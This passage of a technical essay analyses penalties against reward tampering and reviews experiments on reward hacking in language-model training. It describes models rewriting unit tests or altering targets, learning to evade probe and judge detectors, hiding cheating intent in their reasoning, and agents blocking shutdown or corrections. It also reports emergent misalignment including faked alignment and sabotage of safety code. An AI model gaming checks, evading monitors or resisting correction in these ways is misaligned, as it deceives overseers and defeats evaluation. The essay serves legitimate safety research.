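The result still does not help the designer find a proxy, because the proof starts from the true reward function, which she does not have. The proof changes that function gradually until one strict preference becomes a tie.

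### When the agent's predictions are wrong

Even with a complete list of penalized corruptions, a current-function agent may choose a corrupt plan because its model of the world fails to predict the part that the penalty would punish. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends hackability to world models. Two models are *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward function. On the set of all policies, a model is exploitable with respect to the real world unless it ranks every pair correctly, or all policies are equally good either in the model or in the real world.

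The paper also limits how large such a mistake can be. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's *effective horizon* is 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 steps when γ is 0.9. The model and the world cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε on each side as long as

1 / (1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

δ must be at most about 0.012 to rule out disagreements larger than 1 when γ is 0.9, and at most about 0.0001 when γ is 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the future therefore needs a far more accurate model.

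Like the theorems on hackability, these results assume a finite environment in which the reward function reads the true state instead of a history.

### Coverage and the number of tools

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that the gaps in an evaluation grow as agents get more tools. They quote Lin, a former lead of the Qwen language model team, who warns that better tools also "enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers K of them. They argue that the agent puts too little effort into the rest.

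Wang and Huang take it as an axiom that K is less than N, which they consider undeniable for any real evaluation of a complex task. But a designer who hopes to cover every corruption is asking whether K has to be less than N, and the axiom assumes that it does.

To account for tools, they assume that each tool adds at least one quality and that each pair in a fixed share α of all pairs adds another, because the two tools have to work together. With T tools, N is then at least T + αT(T − 1)/2. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share K/N falls towards zero as T grows.

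How soon this matters depends on α, for which they give no estimate. Suppose the designer can make five checks per tool, each covering one quality, and N is no larger than the formula requires. If every pair of tools interacts, she can cover 50 of 55 qualities with ten tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred. If only one pair in a hundred interacts, a hundred tools have about 150 qualities, and she can cover them all. At that rate, she can cover 5,000 of about 6,000 qualities with a thousand tools.

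A single check may also cover many combinations. For example, a penalty for writing to protected memory applies to every sequence of tools that ends in such a write. Wang and Huang discuss a similar objection, that one evaluator could judge an agent's whole course of action. They reply that an evaluator that outputs a single score covers only one dimension, however much it takes into account. But the designer's objective in their model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all N qualities. An evaluator that returned this number would cover one dimension by their count, yet an agent that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the designer wants.

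They also claim that the harm grows as coverage falls, but this does not follow from their earlier result. Suppose there are N equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation makes the agent weigh one of them three times as heavily as each of the others. In their model, the agent loses about 11% of the achievable value when N is 10, but only about 2% when N is 100. The loss shrinks even though coverage falls from 10% to 1%, because the agent still divides most of its effort evenly, as the designer would.

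These results are about neglect when the agent cannot influence the evaluation. Wang and Huang offer only a conjecture about agents that can degrade the evaluation. They suggest that, above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work harder to evaluate than from putting the same effort into the work. They acknowledge that their argument is incomplete.

### Covering only what the agent can reach

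The designer may reply that she never needed a complete list, because a corruption matters only if the agent can find it and gains more from it than from honest work. If the agent cannot carry out the two least profitable corruptions on the menu, three penalties are enough. A further corruption that returned 5.5 would need no penalty.

Some experiments suggest that short lists of corrections can work. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a handwritten reward function. People compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method learns a correction from their preferences. It favours corrections that lower the reward for steps the original function overrated, and then the cycle repeats.

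Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting a few steps may be enough to restore the best behaviour. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method learned good policies from substantially fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward function from scratch.

This method might need five rounds on the menu, because each correction would reveal the next-best corruption. A designer can finish these rounds before launch and then freeze the function, but nobody will be there to run another round if the agent later finds another corruption.

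Good test results reveal little about behaviour outside the test. One way to judge a proxy is to measure its correlation with the true reward in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this correlation places no constraint on situations the reference policy never visits, where the true reward can be arbitrarily bad. For a policy that stays within the visited situations, they prove that the true reward improves on that of the reference policy by at least

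rp − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²).

Here r is the correlation, p is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. Both rewards are on a scale where the reference policy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is 0.9, p is 1 and χ² is 4, the formula guarantees an improvement of about 0.14. If χ² is 9 instead, the lower bound is −0.33, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee no longer applies once the agent enters a situation that the reference policy never visited.

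More capable agents are more likely to enter such situations. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, that discovered a way of cartwheeling so effective that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimising handmade proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of these experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so a designer who tested her reward function before the collapse would have found nothing wrong with it.

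A fixed standard of care also becomes less adequate as the set of options grows. Suppose the designer has a 95% chance of listing each corruption that is within reach and earns more reward than honest work, independently of the others. Her list is complete 77% of the time with five such corruptions, 36% with 20, and 0.6% with 100. If honest work is worth 6 and every corruption 0, the expected intended value falls from about 4.6 to 2.2 and then to 0.04. These figures are too pessimistic where one penalty covers a family of corruptions, because the designer then has fewer chances to miss something.

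Greater ability can also shorten the list of corruptions that need a penalty. A more capable agent may get more reward from honest work, and if honest work on the menu returned 7, the corruption that returns 6.5 would no longer need a penalty. This helps only while the return from honest work can still rise. In the fake-diamond world, more skill cannot raise the honest total of 49, but it might help the agent collect its fakes faster.

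## Setting the trigger and the size of the penalty

Suppose the designer has finished her list and built a *detector*, a rule or model that reads the history and flags the corruptions it recognises. Its *detection rate* is the share of corrupt attempts that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest attempts that it flags. She still has to decide which events should trigger a flag and how much reward to subtract for each one. If the detector is poor, she may be tempted to compensate with a very large penalty.

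### How large the penalty has to be

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. If so, a state that catches few offenders can, in principle, deter others by punishing those few more severely.

To see whether this works for a reward function, consider an agent that can attempt a task honestly or corrupt its observations. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1, while a failed one earns 0. Corruption always works, and earns 1 if the detector misses it. A flagged attempt of either kind earns −P. The false-alarm rate is 5%, and the detection rate is d. On average, the two options are worth:

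- honest attempt: 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05P = 0.38 − 0.05P
- corruption: (1 − d) − dP

Corruption is therefore worth more whenever (d − 0.05)P is less than 0.62 − d.

| Detection rate | Corruption pays if | Value of an honest attempt at that P |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | never | 0.38 (at P = 0) |
| 50% | P is below 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 20% | P is below 2.8 | 0.24 |
| 10% | P is below 10.4 | −0.14 |
| 5% | always | none is large enough |

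When the detection rate is above 62%, the designer needs no penalty beyond withholding the reward. At a detection rate of 5%, the detector flags honest and corrupt attempts equally often, so raising P lowers the value of both by the same amount and corruption stays 0.57 ahead. At 2%, raising P would widen the gap, because the detector flags honest attempts more often than corrupt ones.

A larger penalty cannot replace a trigger that tells corrupt behavior from honest behavior, because the formula multiplies P by d − 0.05, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the model of language-model training in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the same difference determines the direction of learning, and nothing is learned when it is zero.

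A large penalty can also make idleness better than honest work, an option that the comparison between honesty and corruption leaves out. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty needed to deter corruption gives honest work a negative expected reward, so an agent that can sit still, earn 0 and never set off the detector will do that instead. Honest work beats idleness only while P is below 7.6, and a penalty that small deters corruption only if the detection rate is above about 12%. Below that rate, no value of P makes honest work the best option.

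Harder tasks need better detectors. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, honest work beats idleness only while P is below 1.9, and the detection rate must exceed about 34%. The risk of mistaken punishment can also lead people to avoid difficult work. For example, a doctor who fears being wrongly held liable may turn away high-risk patients.

*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys the economic theory of law enforcement, including extensions that cover mistakes and marginal deterrence. *Marginal deterrence* means punishing worse offences more heavily, so that an offender has a reason to stop at a lesser one. A reward function has no marginal deterrence if a single flag sets the reward to its lowest value for the rest of the run. An agent flagged for accidentally smudging a lens loses nothing more by taping over it. After a false alarm, the agent has no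 reason to continue with the task.

### When the agent can predict the detector

These calculations treat detection as random, which makes the designer's problem look easier than it is. A preprogrammed reward function normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same history. A current-function agent can run this function on the histories it predicts, so it can often work out which plans would be flagged before it acts. If the detector catches half the corruptions in a test set, the agent can choose one from the other half. Its risk of detection is then close to zero, so P has little effect on its choice.

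The designer could make the detector partly random, but this helps only with corruptions that it recognises at least some of the time. The average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the detector will catch the corruption the agent chooses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) draws on 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score language models. It similarly concludes that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

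The agent can also use its predictions to avoid false alarms. This makes honest work less risky, but the agent may give up useful actions that happen to look like corruption.

### Legitimate changes

A designer who worries about missing some kind of corruption can use a broader trigger for the penalty, such as any change to the sensors or to the reward function itself. She would no longer have to foresee how the agent might make the change, but the trigger would also fire when the agent turned a camera, cleaned a lens or installed a software update.

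Suppose that cleaning a dirty lens raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, but the detector mistakes 20% of cleaning attempts for tampering. If the penalty is P, an attempt with cleaning is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2P, or 0.48 − 0.2P. This is more than the 0.4 the agent gets without cleaning only if P is below 0.4. With a detection rate of 50%, the designer can set P to 0.3, which deters corruption and still leaves the agent a reason to clean. With a detection rate of 20%, she needs a penalty of at least 2.8, and the agent will leave the lens dirty.

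She could exempt cleaning, but she would then have to describe it well enough for the function to distinguish it from tampering.

### Corrections by the designers

The conflict is sharper for changes to the reward function. The designers may find a mistake after launch and want to fix it, but a penalty on every change gives the agent a reason to stop them, even if it would otherwise be indifferent to corrections. Everitt and Hutter count preventing an update to the reward function as a form of reward tampering. A penalty meant to discourage tampering would therefore encourage this form of it, and would not detect a blocked update because the function stays unchanged.

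As a compromise, the designer could exempt changes that arrive through an approved channel, so that an authorised correction does not itself trigger the penalty. A TI-considering agent may still have an incentive to avoid the correction, so the designer might add a penalty for refusing corrections.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a small gridworld to show how a penalty for refusing shutdown can backfire. To reach its target, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. Without a penalty, the agent's best plan is to walk straight to the target and refuse any request. With a penalty for refusing, the agent makes a detour to press the button so that no request arrives. If the designer instead rewards the agent for accepting requests, it goes out of its way to trigger them.

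In a related experiment, a trained agent got reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. When the reward for updates was large, the agent would often ignore a ripe fruit next to it and head for the supervised fruit to get the update.

In the gridworld, the designer could penalise both refusing a request and pressing the button. Hudson objects that this does not generalise, because the ways to block a request may be too numerous to specify, or the agent may notice one that people missed. The designer again has to write a list, this time of ways to prevent a correction.

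Hudson proposes scoring each action as if the agent were going to refuse any update, and adding a small bonus for choosing to accept. The agent then gains nothing by blocking an update request, because its score already assumes that no update will take effect. It also gains nothing by provoking a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives. The proposal changes what the agent maximises instead of detecting more kinds of misbehaviour.

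### Punishing states or punishing actions

The designer must also decide whether the penalty should depend on who caused the corruption. The simplest rule is to deduct reward whenever a sensor or the reward function is corrupted, which avoids having to determine who is responsible. The agent then has a reason to repair faults and cannot escape the penalty by getting somebody else to cover a camera.

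However, the agent also has a reason to keep people away. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a visitor will cover a camera the agent cannot reach for 20 steps, and that each of those steps carries a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The agent can prevent this by locking the door, which takes two steps that it could have used for honest work worth 0.4 per step. It gives up 0.8 in reward to avoid an expected penalty of 6, so it will lock the door even if the visitor has every right to cover the camera.

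*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) calls this problem an *interference incentive* and gives a test for it. The test removes the reward for the task and keeps only the additional reward or penalty. If the agent could then do better than some default behaviour, such as doing nothing, it has an incentive to interfere. In the example, the average penalty is 6 for doing nothing and zero for locking the door, so the penalty fails the test. A penalty that applies only to the agent's own corruptions passes, because an agent that does nothing receives no penalty and cannot improve on that.

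In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found similar incentives in penalties for unwanted effects on the environment. An agent penalized for irreversible changes may try to stop other agents from making them. They attribute some of these incentives to the *baseline*, the state that the penalty compares with the actual state.

A penalty on actions needs a baseline that separates what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) discusses three candidates. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. A better comparison is with the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The paper adopts a third, the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which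 compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This avoids penalising the same action repeatedly and guarantees that inaction is never penalised.

That guarantee has a drawback when the penalty is for corruption. If somebody leaves a sticker of a diamond on the lens, the agent can collect the extra reward without doing anything this test counts as wrong. Delayed effects are also a problem, because an agent might loosen a bracket so that a camera falls the next day. By then the camera will fall whatever the agent does, so the function has to detect the problem when the agent loosens the bracket. It also has to predict what would have happened otherwise, using only the history and whatever model of the world the designer has given it.

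The test is even harder to write when the agent can act through other people. Suppose the agent persuades a visitor to cover the camera. A function that penalizes only what the agent does directly would miss this. Penalizing everything that would not have happened without the agent would catch it, but would also punish the agent for reporting a fault that leads a technician to open the camera. To separate the two cases, the function has to distinguish legitimate influence on other people from illegitimate influence.

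The agent might also build another program to do the tampering. Hudson extends the transformation to such helpers and successors by penalising actions that create an agent whose goals resist correction. But the result depends on knowing which actions these are, and Hudson leaves to future work a full definition of what counts as creating an agent.

| The penalty applies to | In its favour | Against it |
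|---|---|---|
| Any change to the sensors or reward function | The designer need not foresee how the agent makes the change. | It punishes maintenance and gives the agent a reason to resist corrections. |
| Changes outside approved channels | Maintenance and corrections can go ahead without a penalty. | The agent may misuse an approved channel or block it. |
| Corrupted states, whoever caused them | The function need not establish who is responsible, and the agent has a reason to make repairs. | The agent has a reason to guard the sensors against people. |
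| The agent's own corrupting actions | Doing nothing costs nothing, so the agent need not control other people. | The function needs a test of causation, and the agent may act through others. |

The choice of trigger also changes the detection and false-alarm rates, on which the size of the penalty depends. Suppose the designer starts with a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so that a penalty of 3 is enough. If she exempts lens cleaning, the agent can disguise tampering as cleaning. If this lowers the detection rate to 10%, the required penalty rises above 10.4, which makes the agent prefer doing nothing to honest work. If she instead broadens the trigger and the false-alarm rate rises to 10% while detection stays at 20%, the penalty must be at least 4.4 to deter tampering, but the agent prefers honest work to doing nothing only if the penalty is below 3.6. If the detection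 rate started at 50%, some penalty would still work after either change.

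## Training with the penalty, and what experiments found

The agents in the last few sections were mostly hypothetical. Researchers can test a penalty on real language models, because some of them learn corruptions during training without anyone demonstrating them.

### How a language model in training resembles the preprogrammed agent

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then often train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a task, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a reward model trained on people's preferences, another language model, or a program such as a set of unit tests. Training with a program that checks answers is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

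A grader that stays fixed throughout training is a preprogrammed reward function, so it has the same limits as any function of the history. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

In many coding tasks, the model can also alter the grader, because it works by editing files and the tests are files too. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels, from exploiting surface features such as length to changing the environment where grading takes place. Their examples of the last level include rewriting tests and tampering with observation channels.

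Unlike a current-function agent, a language model in training usually cannot read the penalty and may not know it exists. The penalty directly affects only the corruptions that the model tries, as in Turner's account of training. If the detector misses one of these, the model receives the full reward for it, and that corruption becomes more common.

Most of the training runs described below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same problem, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty therefore discourages cheating only if it brings the cheating response's score below that average.

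### A penalty computed from the right answer

In the Countdown game, a player gets a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a coding task with two files. The file solution.py contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and test.py contains the function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files in full, so it can change anything in either.

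The model gets a reward of 1 if the test passes. The researchers also check the expression against the original numbers and target, which gives them the intended reward. They count a response as reward hacking if the test passes but the expression is wrong.

The researchers trained eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When reinforcement learning was the only training on this task, six got better at the game and two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat.

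The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and did so in more than 96% of their final responses. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

Two of the models cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the o4-mini examples, replaced the checking function with one that always reports success. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not seen them, cheated by changing the target and never edited the test file. In one case, it had the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. It wrote an expression that equals 175 and then changed the target to 175.

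In Everitt and Hutter's terms, the larger model tampered with the reward function, while the smaller one tampered with that function's input. A designer who had studied only the larger model might have penalized edits to the test file, which would have caught almost every cheat by that model but none by the smaller one.

Khalifa and colleagues tested a more general penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again after it had imitated the o4-mini examples. The reward for each response was:

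- 1 if the test passed and the expression was correct
- 1 − p if the test passed but the expression was wrong
- 0 if the test failed

The experiments used values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for p. All three brought hacking below 20%, and the larger penalties worked better. The model's true performance recovered and kept improving during training.

They compared this with telling the model in its prompt not to tamper with the test. That suppressed hacking faster, but the model also got worse at the game. It ended up solving nothing with the stricter of two prompts, and its success rate settled near 40% with the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before the model could imitate them worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

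Under all three penalties, cheating still earns more than failing honestly. Even when p is 0.75, cheating earns 0.25 and an honest failure earns 0. An agent that planned to maximize this reward would cheat on every problem it could not solve.

The penalty may still work because GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem: three correct answers, one cheat and four honest failures. With p at 0.75, the cheat earns 0.25 and the average is about 0.41, so the cheat becomes less likely. But if the other seven responses all fail, the average is about 0.03, and the cheat becomes more likely despite the penalty. The penalty should therefore work better as the model improves at the game.

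It also has the advantage of a detector that never makes a mistake, because the second line of the formula depends on whether the expression is really correct. Designers can rarely count on this. A designer who can check correctness for every response does not need a penalty, because she can reward only correct expressions, which is the formula with p set to 1.

Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that the penalty would not need the true answer here. To cheat, a model has to change something other than the expression, so a program could compare the returned files with the originals and flag any edit outside the expression. This would catch both ways of cheating without a list of tricks. But the check is broad, and it causes no false alarms here only because an honest player has no reason to edit anything else. A programmer working on a real project often has to update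 the tests, and the same check would flag those honest edits.

### Detectors without the right answer

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties that depend on more realistic detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments. They ran each experiment ten times, each time with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training data.

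In the coding environment, the model solves programming problems. It gets a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A loophole lets it substitute its own tests for the real ones. Without a penalty, the model learned to exploit this in all ten runs.

The researchers built two detectors. One, a *probe*, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing a response. The researchers trained it on examples of deception and similar behaviour from unrelated tasks. The other, a *judge*, is a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which reads the response and rates how strongly it looks like reward hacking. Its instructions describe reward hacking in general without mentioning the loophole. Both detectors therefore resemble a penalty written by a designer who knows the general type of corruption but not the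 particular trick. However, the researchers did use examples from the environment to set the judge's threshold.

Each flagged response lost 3 points, but most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. A model trained without the loophole did much better than either.

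For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors by taking the correct label for each response and reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 10% gives 90% accuracy, and reversing 30% gives 70%. The rates for the real detectors come from tests before training.

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 41 points |
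| Judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 64 points |
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Both simulated detectors did as well as the real ones or better, at suppressing hacking and at improving performance.

For the simulated detector with 90% accuracy, the expected rewards explain this. When hacking first spreads, an honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time. The average rewards are then:

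- hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

As in the previous section's calculations, deterrence depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Because the penalty equals the reward for passing, this difference must exceed the share of problems the model fails to solve, which is 65%. The probe's difference is well below 65%, so its penalty was too weak from the start. The judge's difference is just below 65%.

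But the simulated detector with 70% accuracy falls as far short as the probe, and much further short than the judge. On these figures, it should have done no better than the probe and worse than the judge. Wong and colleagues attribute its success to the randomness of its errors, which the model cannot learn to make more frequent. A real detector, however, misses some kinds of response more often than others.

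A hypothetical example shows how training can affect such a pattern. Suppose 90% of a model's hacks are of a kind that the detector catches 80% of the time, and the other 10% are of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. The overall detection rate is 73%. The penalty falls mostly on the first kind, so training makes the second kind relatively more common. If the proportions end up reversed, the detection rate falls to 17%, even though the detector hasn't changed. The language model makes this shift by trial and error, whereas an agent that could plan would have chosen the second kind from the start.

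The models in these experiments learned to avoid detection. In three runs with the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. The researchers then gave the same responses to three other judges not used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. Adding a second judge as a safeguard might therefore help little, because the two would tend to miss the same responses. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better instructions might have prevented this.

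A detector's accuracy before training also didn't reliably predict how well it would work as part of the reward. Qwen3 235B and another judge, GLM 5.1, started with similar accuracy, 86% and 85%, but the model solved 12.7% of the problems after training with Qwen3 235B and 19.4% after training with GLM 5.1. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before rating helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

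### What made the penalties work better

A designer who knows the loophole can train the probe on examples of it. Wong and colleagues collected responses from three runs in which the model had learned to hack, trained a probe on them, and then repeated the same three runs with the probe in place. The model did not learn to hack in any of them. In seven runs with the same loophole but new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the model showed signs of adapting to it, about as strongly as with the general probe. The probe was therefore fully reliable only in the runs that had supplied its examples. This method requires running the training twice, which the researchers think is probably too expensive for most large jobs.

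The penalty could be too weak or too strong. Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all, because the model kept hacking despite the occasional penalty. Heavier penalties and lower thresholds for flagging a response suppressed it better. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, the model stopped solving problems in 40% of runs and gave only incorrect answers that the detector rated as harmless. This resembles the example in the previous section, where an agent avoids false alarms by doing nothing.

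The researchers also tried dropping responses flagged by the probe from training instead of penalising them. The model then had no incentive to change how the probe scored its responses, and the researchers found no sign that it had done so. It still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. Dropping responses flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. On the standard set of problems, which the model solved 20% of the time before training, all unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, only 60% of runs did, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. The calculation above suggests one reason, which is that a model that solves half its problems gains less by cheating, so a detector needs a difference of only 50 points to deter it. Easier problems also give GRPO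 more correct responses to reinforce.

The researchers used the other two environments to test whether these lessons carry over. In one, the model gives medical advice to patients who suggest a diagnosis in their questions, and the suggested diagnosis is wrong half the time. The model gets full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half the reward for wrongly agreeing with the patient. In the other, the model writes short biographies and gets too much reward for the number of facts, whether or not they are true. The researchers compared a plain penalty with one that combined the improvements: a lower threshold, easier problems, and either a more capable judge or a probe that dropped responses.

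| Environment | Detector | Hacking with the plain penalty | Hacking with the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | no reduction | down 22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | some reduction | down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | no reduction | down 86.2 points |

In the medical environment, the improved penalties reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. In the biographies, the improved judge also suppressed hacking completely, but the model was less truthful than it could have been. The reference text supported about 32% of its claims, compared with 49% when the reward was balanced from the start.

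The biography probe caught 68% of hacked biographies collected beforehand, but only about 30% as hacking spread during training. It could detect invented facts in general, but it missed most of the particular ones that training produced. A penalty written in advance could fail for the same reason.

Neither of these two environments involves corruption in the strict sense, because the model exploits a badly specified reward without tampering with the grader. Only the coding task lets the model interfere with the grading. The similar results suggest that detectors have the same weakness against both behaviors, but the evidence about tampering comes from a single loophole.

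### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model plans to cheat, the plan may appear in this reasoning, where a detector can look for it. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied this in coding tasks where a model had access to the program and its tests. The model learned to cheat openly, for instance by overriding the functions that checked its work. A second language model could detect the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning.

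When Baker and colleagues made the second model's verdict part of the reward, the penalty did not reliably stop the cheating. Under strong pressure, the model being trained kept cheating at a high rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat. The researchers suggest that developers may have to avoid penalising the reasoning, even if this has drawbacks, so that it remains useful for detecting misbehaviour.

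Wong and colleagues trained their model without written reasoning, so their detectors could examine only the response or the activations. They cite Drori and colleagues (2026), who found that in models that do reason, even penalising only the final output can make the reasoning less revealing.

A designer who wants to find more kinds of corruption has a reason to leave the model's reasoning out of the penalty. Before launch, that reasoning is one of the few places where she might discover a trick she had not thought of. If she uses it to set the penalty, she may suppress some of the tricks already on her list and lose her best chance of finding the others.

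### Reward hacking in production training

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real products. The model learned to cheat without being penalized, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Failing to punish corruption in one task can therefore lead a model to misbehave in others.

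Three remedies were effective in these experiments. The first was to prevent the cheating, as a good penalty would. The second was to make the model's safety training more varied. The third was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it no longer generalised from this to other kinds of misbehaviour.

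Khalifa and colleagues tried a version of inoculation prompting in the Countdown game. During training, the prompt described the loophole and invited the model to use it, and the model did so almost every time. When the researchers removed that part of the prompt after training, cheating almost disappeared in both models they tested.

Inoculation changes what a model learns from using a corruption, but it doesn't reduce the reward the corruption earns. It therefore suits a developer who trains a model with a flawed grader and then uses the model somewhere else. It helps less with an agent that keeps learning from the same reward function after launch, because that function still rewards cheating.

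### Corruptions outside the penalty

All of these experiments concern corruptions that researchers can recognise, because they need a rule for counting them. In the Countdown game, they can count any response that passes the test with a wrong expression, even if it uses a trick they had never imagined, but only because they can check whether the expression is right. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the rule covers one known loophole, so a low hacking rate there is not evidence that other corruptions, which nobody has defined, are rare.

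Researchers can test whether a penalty for one kind of corruption reduces another kind that the penalty does not cover. In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in less than 1% of attempts, although they had never been trained to do it. Retraining a model not to exploit the earlier environments did not eliminate tampering with the reward function, and neither did training the model to be harmless.

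Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) later examined the quality of this evidence and of 18 other studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole behaviour in question, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They gave the tampering study the middle rating, "proceed with caution", on all three.

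They therefore class its evidence as "weakly plausible", their term for evidence that supports the concern but has serious limitations. The label is not an estimate of how likely the behaviour is. Their main reservation is that the series of environments was artificial, so it remains unclear whether a model would progress from small exploits to tampering in ordinary training. They think the low rate suggests that models rarely take this step spontaneously, not that models are unable to take it. The models in the study are also several generations old.

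Khalifa and colleagues ran a newer test of the Countdown penalty, on a model that had learned one way of cheating and was then given other tasks. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. On these problems, it usually cheated by writing the expected answers into its code instead of replacing the test. The table shows the share of solutions that another language model judged to be cheats, among those that passed the visible tests.

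| Training | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown game without a penalty | 38% | 14% |
| Countdown game with the largest penalty | 15% | 3% |

The penalty applied only to the Countdown game, yet it more than halved a kind of cheating it had never punished. The remaining cheating rate on HumanEval was still 15%, about five times the 3% rate before any of this training. The experiment also cannot show whether the penalty taught the model to avoid cheating in general or only kept it from practising cheating. The result comes from a single model, and the language model that counted the cheats agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges.

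Outside coding, the range of possible exploits is much wider. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often finished models exploit flaws in eight kinds of task. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service assistant can raise its ratings by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers. All the leading models they tested, most of them from 2025, exploited the flaws at least occasionally in more than half of the tasks. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

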